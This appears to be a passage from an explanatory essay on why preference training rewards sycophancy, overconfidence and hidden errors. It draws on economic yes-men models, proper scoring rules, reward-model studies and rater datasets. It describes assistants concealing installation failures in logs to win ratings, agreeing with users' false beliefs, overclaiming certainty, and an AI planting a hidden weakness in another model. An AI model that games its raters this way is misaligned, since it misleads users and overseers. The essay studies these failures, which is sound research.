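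Economists have studied the same problem in firms. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that employees whose pay depends on a supervisor's judgment have an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion. This incentive arises because the firm needs to make them work hard. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the basic model.

A boss wants to know a number X, such as the best setting for part of a design. An employee can investigate and obtain an estimate S, which is more accurate the harder the employee works. The boss has a rougher estimate, B. Nobody will ever learn X, so the boss cannot pay for accuracy directly and instead pays more the closer the employee's report is to B. This encourages effort because both estimates center on X, so an employee who measures X more accurately will also come closer to B on average.

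The difficulty begins when the employee can also learn about B, the boss's estimate. Suppose the employee measures 10, with a typical error of 1, and the boss's estimate has a typical error of 2. A colleague says the boss's estimate is 14, but such gossip is typically off by about 2.2. Neither the boss nor the employee has any other information. The gossip is weak evidence about X, because the boss's estimate is itself evidence about X, so the employee's best estimate of X is 10.4. The best prediction of the boss's estimate, however, is 12. If pay falls with the square of the distance from the boss's estimate, the employee earns the most by reporting 12. If the employee knew for certain that the boss's estimate was 14, the best report would be 14, and the boss would learn nothing from it.

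The boss in this example is not vain and would prefer to hear 10.4. Prendergast finds that a firm may do best by giving up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. The nearest equivalent in training a language model is weaker optimization, which preserves more of the starting model's truthfulness but also more of its faults.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that firms don't have to make this trade. They show that under a better contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. This is possible in principle because the boss's estimate depends on X, which gives the firm some information it can use to reward the truth. No contract could do this in the church example, because the rater there has no such information.

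A simpler remedy, *Why Yes Men* observes, is for the boss in this model to hide any opinion until the last possible moment. If the boss also compares employees' reports, the employees should not discuss their estimates with one another. The post adds that real bosses with yes-men usually do the opposite. One explanation it offers is that these bosses' own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

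It is hard to keep raters' opinions secret from a language model. Users often reveal their opinion in the question, for instance by asking the model to confirm something. Even if they don't, a model trained on a vast amount of human writing can predict what most people believe. The model also does not have to work out any one rater's opinion, because training shifts it toward whatever answers have scored well. Hiding the raters' identities would protect against answers tailored to one person's quirks, but not against repeating an error that most raters share.

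### A rater who knows how the answerer behaves

A rater who knows the answerer's habits might see through a misleading answer. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the rater reasons perfectly and knows both the exact policy and the environment. The rater may still misjudge a particular sequence of events, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Such a rater could even give correct feedback without observing anything, by calculating the policy's expected value.

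Suppose the installation in the CUDA example succeeds half the time. If the rater knows that the software assistant always tries to install CUDA and hides any errors, a log that shows only the drivers must mean a hidden failure, so the rater values it at −5 points. A complete success is worth 11, so the rater values the policy at the average, 3.0, which is its true value. If the rater knows instead that the assistant always stops after the drivers, the same log is worth 1. The rater values the policy of showing errors at 3.5, also its true value, and so correctly ranks it best.

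This guarantee applies to whole policies, whereas preference training usually compares individual outputs. Suppose the assistant stops after the drivers half the time and otherwise attempts the installation with errors hidden, and the rater knows this. When only the drivers appear in the log, there is a one-in-three chance that the assistant hid a failure, so the rater values the log at −1. The rater still values the policy as a whole correctly, at 2 points. But in a direct comparison, a hidden failure scores −1 and a visible one −4. Training on such comparisons would favor hiding the error, even though the rater knows exactly how the assistant behaves. Similarly, Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers know how often ordinary outlets slant the news, and slanting still occurs.

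A fixed reward model adds another problem because it gives a single score to a log that shows only the drivers, even though the correct value is 1 under one policy and −5 under another. Suppose developers collect comparisons while the assistant always stops when it leaves such a log, and the reward model learns the value 1. An attempt with hidden errors then appears to be worth 6.0 points on average, compared with 3.5 for an attempt with visible errors. Training with this reward model shifts the assistant toward hiding errors, and that shift makes the score of 1 wrong.

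The developers could collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. If raters have noticed the change, the log's score falls to −5 and showing errors scores highest again. The assistant then stops producing such logs, and raters no longer see any that conceal a failure. If raters gradually start trusting these logs again, hiding errors will once more score highest. More frequent updates would shorten the delay, but raters would still have to recognize each change in the assistant's behavior.

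### Is it easier to judge an answer than to produce one?

Many researchers hope raters can know enough even when the model is more capable than the raters are, because judging work is often easier than doing it. If so, more raters would know the answer or find evidence strong enough to decide between the two answers. The argument has little bearing on whether an answerer can predict raters' opinions or whether raters understand the answerer's habits.

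Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging work is easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe, for example, that there are many problems for which a computer can quickly check a solution but not quickly find one. Leike also noted that spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and that customers can compare smartphones they could never build.

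Leike also considers academic research, which is notoriously hard to judge. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, typically takes more than a thousand hours, while four reviewers together spend about twelve on it. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. That is better than the 62.5% expected if each committee rejected three-quarters of papers at random, but shared prejudices could also raise agreement without making the committees right. If judging takes about one-eightieth as long as writing, a rater needs more than an hour to judge an answer that would take a person a hundred hours to write.

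There are also clear exceptions, some of which Leike names himself. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Nutritional supplements often lack the benefits or even the ingredients that their makers claim, and a customer without a laboratory cannot tell. Leike notes that low-quality products often flood such markets. By the incentive test, an honest label earns no more than a false one, because the customer's choice does not depend on whether the label is true.

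Critics reply that the example from computer science proves less than it appears to. It concerns NP, a class of problems defined roughly as those with solutions that are easy to check, so it is not surprising that checking is easier than solving within this class. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

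Defenders of the principle answer that a person who delegates work can demand a program that obviously stops and send back anything they can't follow. The person can also, they add, ask a second AI system to look for faults, since a flaw that takes days to find may take minutes to confirm once the system points it out.

This is a good answer when the person can choose among many acceptable solutions. It helps less with a question of fact, which may have only one true answer and no way for the rater to check it. A rater who rejects both "1740s" and "1840s" rewards neither, even if one is correct. Producing the answer can also be easier than checking it. A model trained on the parish history can recall the date at once, while the rater would have to find the book.

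Optimization pressure makes judging harder as well. Leike warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. In his example, a malicious AI system plants a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. Preference training creates a milder form of this problem without any malice, because it also favors false answers whose faults the raters overlook. The rater must therefore be able to tell the true answer from the most persuasive false one that training might produce, even if typical answers are easy to judge.

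Experiments with AI assistance have given mixed results. In one, cited in Leike's 2022 essay, people found 50% more flaws when a model wrote critiques for them. Leike describes a later one in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI researchers trained a model to point out bugs that people had deliberately inserted into code, and it became better at finding them. The researchers then asked people to judge whether programs worked, without running them or writing tests. People did somewhat better on average with the model's help, but the difference could have been due to chance. Finding more flaws did not clearly lead to better verdicts, which determine the reward in preference training.

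By January 2026, Leike was more optimistic about alignment overall but still saw this problem as unsolved. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that people could still read and understand what models produced, and that many current methods depended on this. His team at Anthropic had spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks without clear-cut answers and had made little progress. He expected that current methods would no longer work the same way once models acted in ways people could not understand.

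## Why honest uncertainty can lose even with an informed rater

If the rater knows the correct answer and always prefers it, the answerer has a reason to name whichever answer it thinks is more likely. But answerers are often unsure, and a truthful answer then has to convey how sure they are. Suppose the answerer is 70% sure of A and can state any probability, such as "70% A" or "certainly A", to a rater who knows whether A is true. The way the rater compares stated probabilities determines whether saying 70% earns the most reward.

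### Preferring more confidence in the truth

A natural rule is to prefer whichever answer gives the truth a higher probability. If the truth is either A or B, "90% A" beats "70% A" when A is true but loses when B is true, because it gave B only 10% rather than 30%.

Suppose the competing answers state probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. An answer's chance of winning then equals the probability it put on the truth. Saying "70% A" wins with probability 0.7 if A is true and 0.3 if it is false, so an answerer that is 70% sure of A wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time by being honest. Saying "certainly A" wins whenever A is true, which is 70% of the time. Overclaiming raises the chance of winning even for an answerer that is only 51% sure, from just over 50% to 51%.

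The result does not depend on the even spread, which just simplifies the arithmetic. Raising the stated probability wins some extra comparisons if A is true and loses those same comparisons if A is false. So if A is more likely than not, a higher stated probability wins more comparisons on average.

Forecasting contests have the same flaw. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she considers 80% likely. The paper also quotes the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, who modeled the other entrants' likely forecasts as well as the games and submitted the forecast with the best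 chance of finishing in the top five.

### Matching the strength of preference to a proper score

Suppose raters apply the Brier score, which would reward honesty if the answerer received the score itself. If raters only use it to pick the better answer, they make the same choices as before, because on any single question the answer with the better Brier score is the one with more confidence on the truth.

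Saying "certainly A" instead of "70% A" raises the score by 0.09 if A is true and lowers it by 0.51 if A is false. Of these two answers, certainty is the better choice only if the answerer is more than 85% sure of A. But a rater who always picks the answer with the better score ignores the size of the difference, so the small gain and the large loss count equally. Certainty is then the better choice for any answerer that is more than 50% sure.

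Suppose instead that the log-odds of the rater's choice equal the difference in Brier score, and that the reward model can identify which answer is right. The reward model then learns that claiming certainty instead of 70% gains 0.09 when the answer is right and loses 0.51 when it is wrong. Its reward equals the Brier score plus a constant for each question, so it is a proper score, and an answerer that is 70% sure loses 0.09 on average by claiming certainty. Log-odds equal to any fixed positive multiple of the difference would also give a proper score.

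If the reward model cannot tell the questions apart, it learns a single reward gap between the two answers from the average win rate. The table shows how often "certainly A" beats "70% A" when A is true on 70% of the questions.

| How the rater chooses | Wins if A is true | Wins if A is false | Wins on average | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better Brier score | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
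| Log-odds equal the score difference | 52% | 38% | 48% | −0.09 |
| Log-odds equal 20 times the difference | 86% | about 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Chance of winning is one half plus half the difference | 54.5% | 24.5% | 45.5% | −0.18 |

In the first row, overclaiming gains 0.85 even though the rater knows every answer and never picks the worse one. The raters in the second row reward honesty, but they are very indecisive. When A is true, they still prefer "certainly B" to "certainly A" 27% of the time. If their choices were about ten times as sensitive to the score, the two answers would win equally often, and with any more sensitivity overclaiming would win. Raters who are better at picking the better answer can therefore create a worse incentive.

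Honest uncertainty can lose even with an informed rater because a pairwise comparison records which answer lost, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that preference learning tends to give very good and very bad results less weight than averaging their values would. A confident falsehood is a very bad result, so preference learning tends to understate its harm.

The last row follows a lottery that Witkowski and colleagues designed for contests. A better score raises a forecaster's chance of winning in proportion to the difference in scores, and they prove that honest forecasting is then the best strategy. They also prove that no deterministic contest can always make honesty strictly best. To follow the lottery in this example, the rater would have to choose "70% A" over "certainly A" 45.5% of the time when A is true, but someone asked to pick the better answer has no reason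 to do that.

An informed rater is therefore not enough when answers state probabilities. The strength of the rater's preferences must also match a proper score, and the reward model must preserve that match. Since developers usually record only which answer won, that strength shows only in how consistently raters choose. Raters can also penalize false claims too heavily. If the penalty were three times that of the Brier score, an answerer that is 70% sure of A would get its highest expected reward by stating 44%.

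Experts who know the truth do not automatically grade this way. Lu and colleagues study how instructors score students' reviews of classmates' homework. Under a proper score, a student who has no idea whether a step of a proof is correct must do at least as well, on average, by leaving that step out of the review as by guessing. They state that neither the instructors' scores nor those of an AI judge given the instructor's own review are proper.

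Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, measured a related distortion. Their language model predicts what will happen when a robot arm pushes a cube past an object it should not touch. They simulated each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, which gave them the true frequencies of 12 possible outcomes. A judge that knew the actual outcome then picked the closer of two described outcomes.

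The model was accurate before this training. Fitting it to the judge's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 simulations produced. An outcome that never happens can still win comparisons by resembling what did happen, as "three ports" won by never being far off. Training on the same comparisons with a different objective, which used the judge's rule to infer how often each outcome occurred, put at most 1.4 points on such outcomes. The choices therefore contained the information needed to estimate those frequencies, but the Bradley-Terry fit trained the model on how often an outcome wins rather than how often it occurs. This was one small model on one simulated task, and its probabilities were its chances of naming each outcome, not a confidence stated in an answer.

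### How people respond to hedged answers

Language models seldom state their confidence as a number. They write "I think" or "I'm not sure", or they state the answer plainly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. People relied on openings that expressed confidence nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones about as often. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. So people treated an unhedged answer much like one that claimed to be sure. DeVilling (2025) similarly argues in *The Polite Liar*, a philosophical essay, that a model whose internal probabilities are well calibrated can still mislead people if it words every answer as a fact.

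People who have an answer key can ignore how confidently an answer is worded. In an experiment in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people used reference answers to mark answers as correct or incorrect, with three people marking each version of the same 100 answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for confident ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. Under such marking, a hedge doesn't lower the score of a correct answer or raise the score of a wrong one. An answerer that is 70% sure of A has an expected score of 0.70 for giving A, however it describes its confidence.

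Ordinary preference data shows a small penalty for hedging. Zhou and colleagues searched four public datasets of compared answers and found hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. When one text hedged and the other was plain, raters preferred the hedged text 9% less often. Emphatically confident texts also lost slightly to plain ones. The texts differed in content too, so some of the hedged answers may have lost because they were worse.

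Experiments that vary only the wording avoid this problem. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarizes one by Kim and colleagues from 2024, in which people used a language model's answers to search questions. When the model hedged in the first person, people got more of their own final answers right, but they trusted the model less and were less ready to act on its answers. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on these ratings. People judged the model equally honest and competent either way.

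*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment that added hedges to an AI partner's contributions exactly where they were wrong. People then accepted 34% of the wrong contributions instead of 59%, while their acceptance of the correct, unhedged ones barely changed. Users should want this result, but if acceptance were the reward, the AI would lose 25 percentage points on its wrong contributions by admitting doubt about them. When the AI used its own measure of uncertainty to decide where to hedge, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct contributions, and none of the changes in acceptance was statistically significant.

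People value hedges more when they find out whether the answer was right. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave participants a point for relying on a correct answer, took one away for relying on a wrong answer, and told them the result after each of 50 rounds. When the system hedged only on wrong answers, participants soon learned to ignore nearly all of its hedged answers and trust the rest, and they made the right decision 97% of the time. A rater who only compares two answers doesn't get this feedback.

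### Reward models penalize doubt more heavily

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. It worded each answer both as "The answer is…" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A reward model that can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged, and should score a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one. The first two columns of results are for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The last column shows the average drop in accuracy across four sets of questions when the correct answer was hedged.

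| Reward model | Prefers a wrong answer with a hedge to the same answer without | Prefers a hedged correct answer to a plain wrong one | Average loss of accuracy from the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 46.0% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 27.1 points |

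These rewards are worse than the overclaiming rule at the start of this section, which at least favors less confidence in a falsehood. The one exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong options, where it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

The oldest model, DeBERTa, lost the least accuracy, partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with. Zhou and colleagues had tested the same model in 2024 on opening phrases without an answer. The model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

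Reward models can recognize good answers without this penalty. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging and removed it. The average loss of accuracy then fell below 2 points for every model, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models also tended to prefer plain wording on questions they ranked correctly and hedged wording on those they got wrong.

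Explicit confidence ratings have a similar effect. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10) confidence ratings to identical answers. The reward models they tested consistently scored answers higher when they carried high ratings, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. They then retrained a reward model to favor high ratings on chosen answers and low ratings on rejected ones. This reduced overconfidence, but it ties confidence to raters' preferences, which don't always favor the true answer.

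### AI judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* also tested five AI judges. When they compared a correct answer with a wrong one, both plainly worded, GPT-4o chose the correct one 93.3% of the time and the much smaller Llama-3-8B 77.0%. When the correct answer contained a hedge, GPT-4o chose it 88.3% of the time and Llama-3-8B 46.8%. In another test, a larger Llama model preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% when GPT-4o's answers contained hedges.

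An answer key had protected human raters from being swayed by hedged wording, but it did not protect the AI judges in the same way. With the key, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged. Some of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", come close to declining to answer, so a strict grader might reasonably reject them. On the same set, GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers (88.5%) than of the plain ones (86.5%). The larger judges were generally less sensitive to wording, and newer models have since replaced all the judges tested, so the effect may now be smaller.

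Developers can also tell a judge to reward honest doubt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a way to produce preference data with AI judges, and its instructions include a separate rating for whether an answer's confidence fits its correctness. They group correct, confident answers with answers that precisely flag their own possible mistakes. A judge can apply this rating only if it can tell which answers are correct, and the wording does not make the ratings a proper score.

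### Whether training produces overconfident models

A biased reward pushes the answerer toward overconfidence, though perhaps too weakly to matter. Leng and colleagues compared publicly available models before and after preference training, asking them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings varied widely before training, but most were near the top of the scale afterwards.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, got a different result when they trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that penalized hedging most heavily in the earlier tests. After 600 training steps, the model's stated confidence was no higher than at the start. It rose only when they also penalized long answers. The model then wrote shorter answers, became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. A reward model's preference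 for confidence may therefore have little effect until developers block easier ways to raise the score, such as writing longer answers.

When answers can be checked, developers can avoid the problem by using the Brier score as the reward. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), this sharply reduced confident wrong answers and slightly raised accuracy.

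## What tests of human raters and their reward models show

Developers can test a preference reward on questions whose answers they know. For each question, they write a true answer and a false one, measure how strongly raters favor one over the other or how far apart the reward model scores them, and average the results. The outcome depends heavily on how they write the pairs and compute the average.

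### How to run the test

The questions should include some on which popular opinion is wrong, and the false answers should be as persuasive as the ones that training might produce.

The two answers in a pair should also match in length, tone, detail and stated confidence. Otherwise the test measures those qualities too. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the reward model used in training Anthropic's Claude 2 on prompts in which a user states a misconception. A persuasive answer that agreed with the user beat a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually lost to a correction that explained the mistake, and even on the hardest misconceptions it won only 45% of the time. Both corrections were true, so much of the 95% win rate came from the bare correction's lack of explanation.

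Several people must then judge each pair, because one person's choice doesn't show how often an answer would win. If three out of five raters choose the false answer, its log-odds are ln(3/2), or 0.41. A unanimous vote would give infinite log-odds, so analysts often add half a vote to each side. A false answer that loses 5–0 then has log-odds of −2.4. A reward model's score gaps are already log-odds, so they need no conversion.

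The last step is to average the log-odds instead of counting wins. Suppose a developer compares one true answer with ten false ones to the same question. Nine of the false answers are plausible and win 60% of the time. The tenth is absurd and wins 1% of the time. The false answers win 54% of all comparisons, which suggests that the reward favors them. But their average log-odds are

0.9 × ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.09,

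which slightly favors the truth. A reward model fitted to these choices would score the false answers 0.09 lower than the true one on average, and light training moves a model according to average scores. The one crushing defeat outweighs nine narrow wins. If the starting model writes some answers more often than others, they should count for more in the average.

### From raters' bias to the reward

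Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, made this average into a formal measure of bias and worked out what it implies for training. They consider prompts that reveal a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that do not. A mixed pair contains one answer of each kind. For a prompt x, the mixed-pair bias statistic is

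B(x) = the average, over mixed pairs, of ln(P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred)).

The average weights each answer by how likely the starting model is to write it. If B(x) is positive, raters lean toward answers that agree with the user on that prompt. This need not reflect their own opinions on the topic, because B can be positive for prompts from both sides of a political argument if raters like answers that take the user's side.

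Under the main theorem about reward learning, the sign of B(x) determines which kind of answer the reward favors on average. The theorem assumes that raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward model learns them perfectly from unlimited data. The score gap within every mixed pair then equals the log-odds of the raters' choice. Averaging those gaps over all mixed pairs shows that the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones is exactly B(x).

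Real choices fit the Bradley-Terry model only roughly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version that allows for error. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The reward gap in favor of agreement is then at least

B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the correction is 0.22. Any bias above 0.22 then guarantees that the reward favors agreement on average. When the bias does not exceed the correction, this guarantee can fail. In one constructed example, raters usually prefer an agreeing answer to one corrective answer, that corrective answer to a second one, and the second one to the agreeing answer. The bias statistic is 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward scores the agreeing answers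 0.07 lower on average.

One reason raters lean toward agreement with a false belief, Shapira and colleagues suggest, may be that an agreeable answer feels more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the belief. Or the rater may hold the same misconception, in which case the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that independent raters would produce less sycophantic rewards, but they do not test this. Another possible reason comes from Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of the news market, in which readers think less of a source that contradicts them even though they want only the truth.

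### How training multiplies a bias

Shapira and colleagues measure optimization pressure by the tilt, 1/β, where β is the penalty weight. At the exact optimum, training weights each answer by exp(tilt × score).

If a starting model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If every agreeing answer scores 0.85 more than every correction, training at a tilt of 1 multiplies those odds by exp(0.85), or 2.34. The new odds are 0.585, so the model agrees 37% of the time. At a tilt of 3, the multiplier is exp(3 × 0.85), or 12.8, and the model agrees 76% of the time.

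| Starting share of agreeing answers | Reward for agreement compared with correction | Share at tilt 1 | Share at tilt 3 | Share at tilt 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.85 higher | 37% | 76% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.85 higher | 2.3% | 11% | 98% |
| 20% | 0.85 lower | 10% | 1.9% | less than 0.01% |

Under light pressure, the share changes by roughly p × (1 − p) × tilt × gap, where p is the starting share. The product p × (1 − p) is 0.16 when the model initially agrees 20% of the time and about 0.01 when it initially agrees 1% of the time. A low starting share therefore protects truthful answers only while the pressure is light, as the second row shows.

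The example gives every agreeing answer the same score. When scores vary, Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement exactly when agreement is positively correlated with exp(tilt × score) among the starting model's answers. When the tilt is small, this condition reduces to comparing the average scores of agreeing and non-agreeing answers, so the average log-odds are informative. When the tilt is larger, the highest-scoring answers of each kind matter more than the average.

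The earlier example of ten false answers illustrates the difference. Suppose the starting model gives the true answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the false answers at random. Below a tilt of about 0.1, training slightly reduces the share of false answers, as expected from the average of −0.09. At a tilt of 1, the share rises from 50% to 57%, because training has almost eliminated the absurd answer and each of the nine plausible ones scores higher than the truth.

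A few very high-scoring corrections can also lead training to favor truthful answers, even when agreement scores higher on average. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, but at a tilt of 1 its share of answers falls from 20% to 4%.

A developer who plans to optimize hard should therefore average exp(tilt × score) separately for the true and the false answers and compare the two, rather than rely on the average log-odds alone. In the example with ten false answers, if the true answer's score is set to zero and the tilt is 1, the average is 1 for the true answer and 1.35 for the false ones.

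Developers can also favor high-scoring answers without further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. If 20% of the answers agree with a false belief and each of them outscores every correction, the selected answer agrees 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% of the time with sixteen. If every correction outscores every agreeing answer instead, four candidates reduce agreement from 20% to 0.16%. Shapira and colleagues prove the general rule, which weights each answer by the share of the model's answers that it outscores, raised to the power N − 1, so adding candidates shifts weight toward the highest-scoring answers.

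### What public reward models prefer

To find out how often real rewards favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions from SycophancyEval, a test set that Sharma and colleagues built from existing collections of factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. In other prompts, the user disputes the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

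For each prompt, a language model wrote 128 answers. It was instructed to support the user's view in half of them, and to check the facts and correct any mistake in the other half. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the 64 agreeing answers had a higher average score than the 64 corrections. The proportion was slightly higher when the user disputed an answer than when they suggested one. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

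On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, the corrections scored higher on average, so training with these rewards would push a model toward the truth on most of the questions. The rewards still fell far short of incentive compatibility.

Shapira and colleagues then found that the gap measured on one model's answers predicted the direction in which best-of-N selection changed another model's answers. They divided the prompts by whether the reward favored agreeing with the user or correcting the user. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the first group of prompts and less often on the second. The researchers also found that a publicly available model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users more often than the version it started from, although they compared only one such pair of models.

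The experiment's main weakness is that the two instructions may have produced answers that differ in warmth or assertiveness as well as in truth. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured preference for agreement may be a preference for an encouraging style. The reward models were also small compared with those that leading companies use. The 30–40% figure is evidence that the problem is common in public reward models, but it is not an estimate for any particular commercial one. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty that would keep training from increasing agreement, but they did not train a model with it.

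### What people prefer

Sharma and colleagues examined human choices to find the source of the bias. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices collected by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They estimated how each feature affected the chance that an answer was chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of the choice, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

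Five crowdworkers judged each pair of answers in a set based on 266 misconceptions. Without looking anything up, they chose between a correction with an explanation and a persuasive defense of the misconception. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The workers were not the users who had stated the false beliefs, so they had no views of their own to defend. Their mistakes are more likely to reflect what they didn't know, or how convincing they found the false answer.

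Agreeing with a user is often correct, however, so a general preference for agreeable answers does not show that people prefer falsehoods. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated these two preferences. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user claim deserved agreement and how each answer responded to it, across tens of thousands of human choices from three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask two models a question and vote for the better answer. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Community Alignment, people from five countries choose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs.

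The table covers comparisons in which only one of the two answers had the fault named in the column heading. The percentages are calculated from the counts that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report.

| Dataset | How often an answer that wrongly agrees wins | How often an answer that wrongly contradicts the user wins |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

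The faulty answers in the first column wrongly agree with the user, so a preference for agreement favors them and a preference for truth counts against them. Both preferences count against the faulty answers in the second column, which wrongly contradict the user. If raters cared only about agreement, wrongly agreeing answers would win as often as wrongly contradicting answers lost. In HH-RLHF the two figures are almost the same, at 58% and 59%. In Chatbot Arena they are 55% and 74%, so something besides agreement influenced those votes, plausibly truth. The comparison is rough because the grader counted an answer as wrongly agreeing if it merely failed to challenge a doubtful claim, but as wrongly contradicting only if it strongly challenged a valid one.

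The grader also adds uncertainty. It matched the researchers' majority verdict on 92% of 299 test examples, but when three different models graded the same answers, the share marked as wrongly agreeing ranged from 31% to 42%. Random labeling errors would pull the percentages in the table toward 50%, so the true preferences may be stronger than they appear.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data give little support to the idea that people generally prefer flattery. They add that a 2026 analysis by Cheng and colleagues found that preferred answers were more socially sycophantic in four datasets, again by small margins. But a weak preference can have a large effect after training. A win rate of 58% corresponds to log-odds of 0.32. If that bias were the same on every question, and the starting model wrongly agreed 20% of the time, training would raise that share to 39% at a tilt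 of 3 and 86% at a tilt of 10.

The bias varies with the question and with who is asking. On mistaken claims about morality or personal relationships, the more agreeable answer's win rate in Chatbot Arena exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points. The margin was 3 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own questions, so the large margin there fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who share the misconception in the prompt. But the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, and across all claims HH-RLHF showed a slightly stronger preference for agreeable answers than Chatbot Arena.

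Raters also rewarded correction in some cases. When Chatbot Arena users made a false claim but seemed open to correction, the less agreeable answer won more often, by 3.5 points. In Community Alignment, raters tended to prefer less agreeable answers, by 7.7 points, when a user expressed an unsupported belief about themselves.

Even raters who favor agreement only when the user's claim is valid can produce a biased reward. If most claims in the data are valid, answers that agree will rightly win most comparisons. A reward model that cannot distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may then learn to favor agreement in general, just as the electronics shop's reward model learned to favor "yes". Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the balance of the data before training and giving more weight to cases where the user needs correction.

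### When training makes errors harder to see

The studies above measure preferences between existing answers. Training can also change the answers so that raters find mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this with real people.

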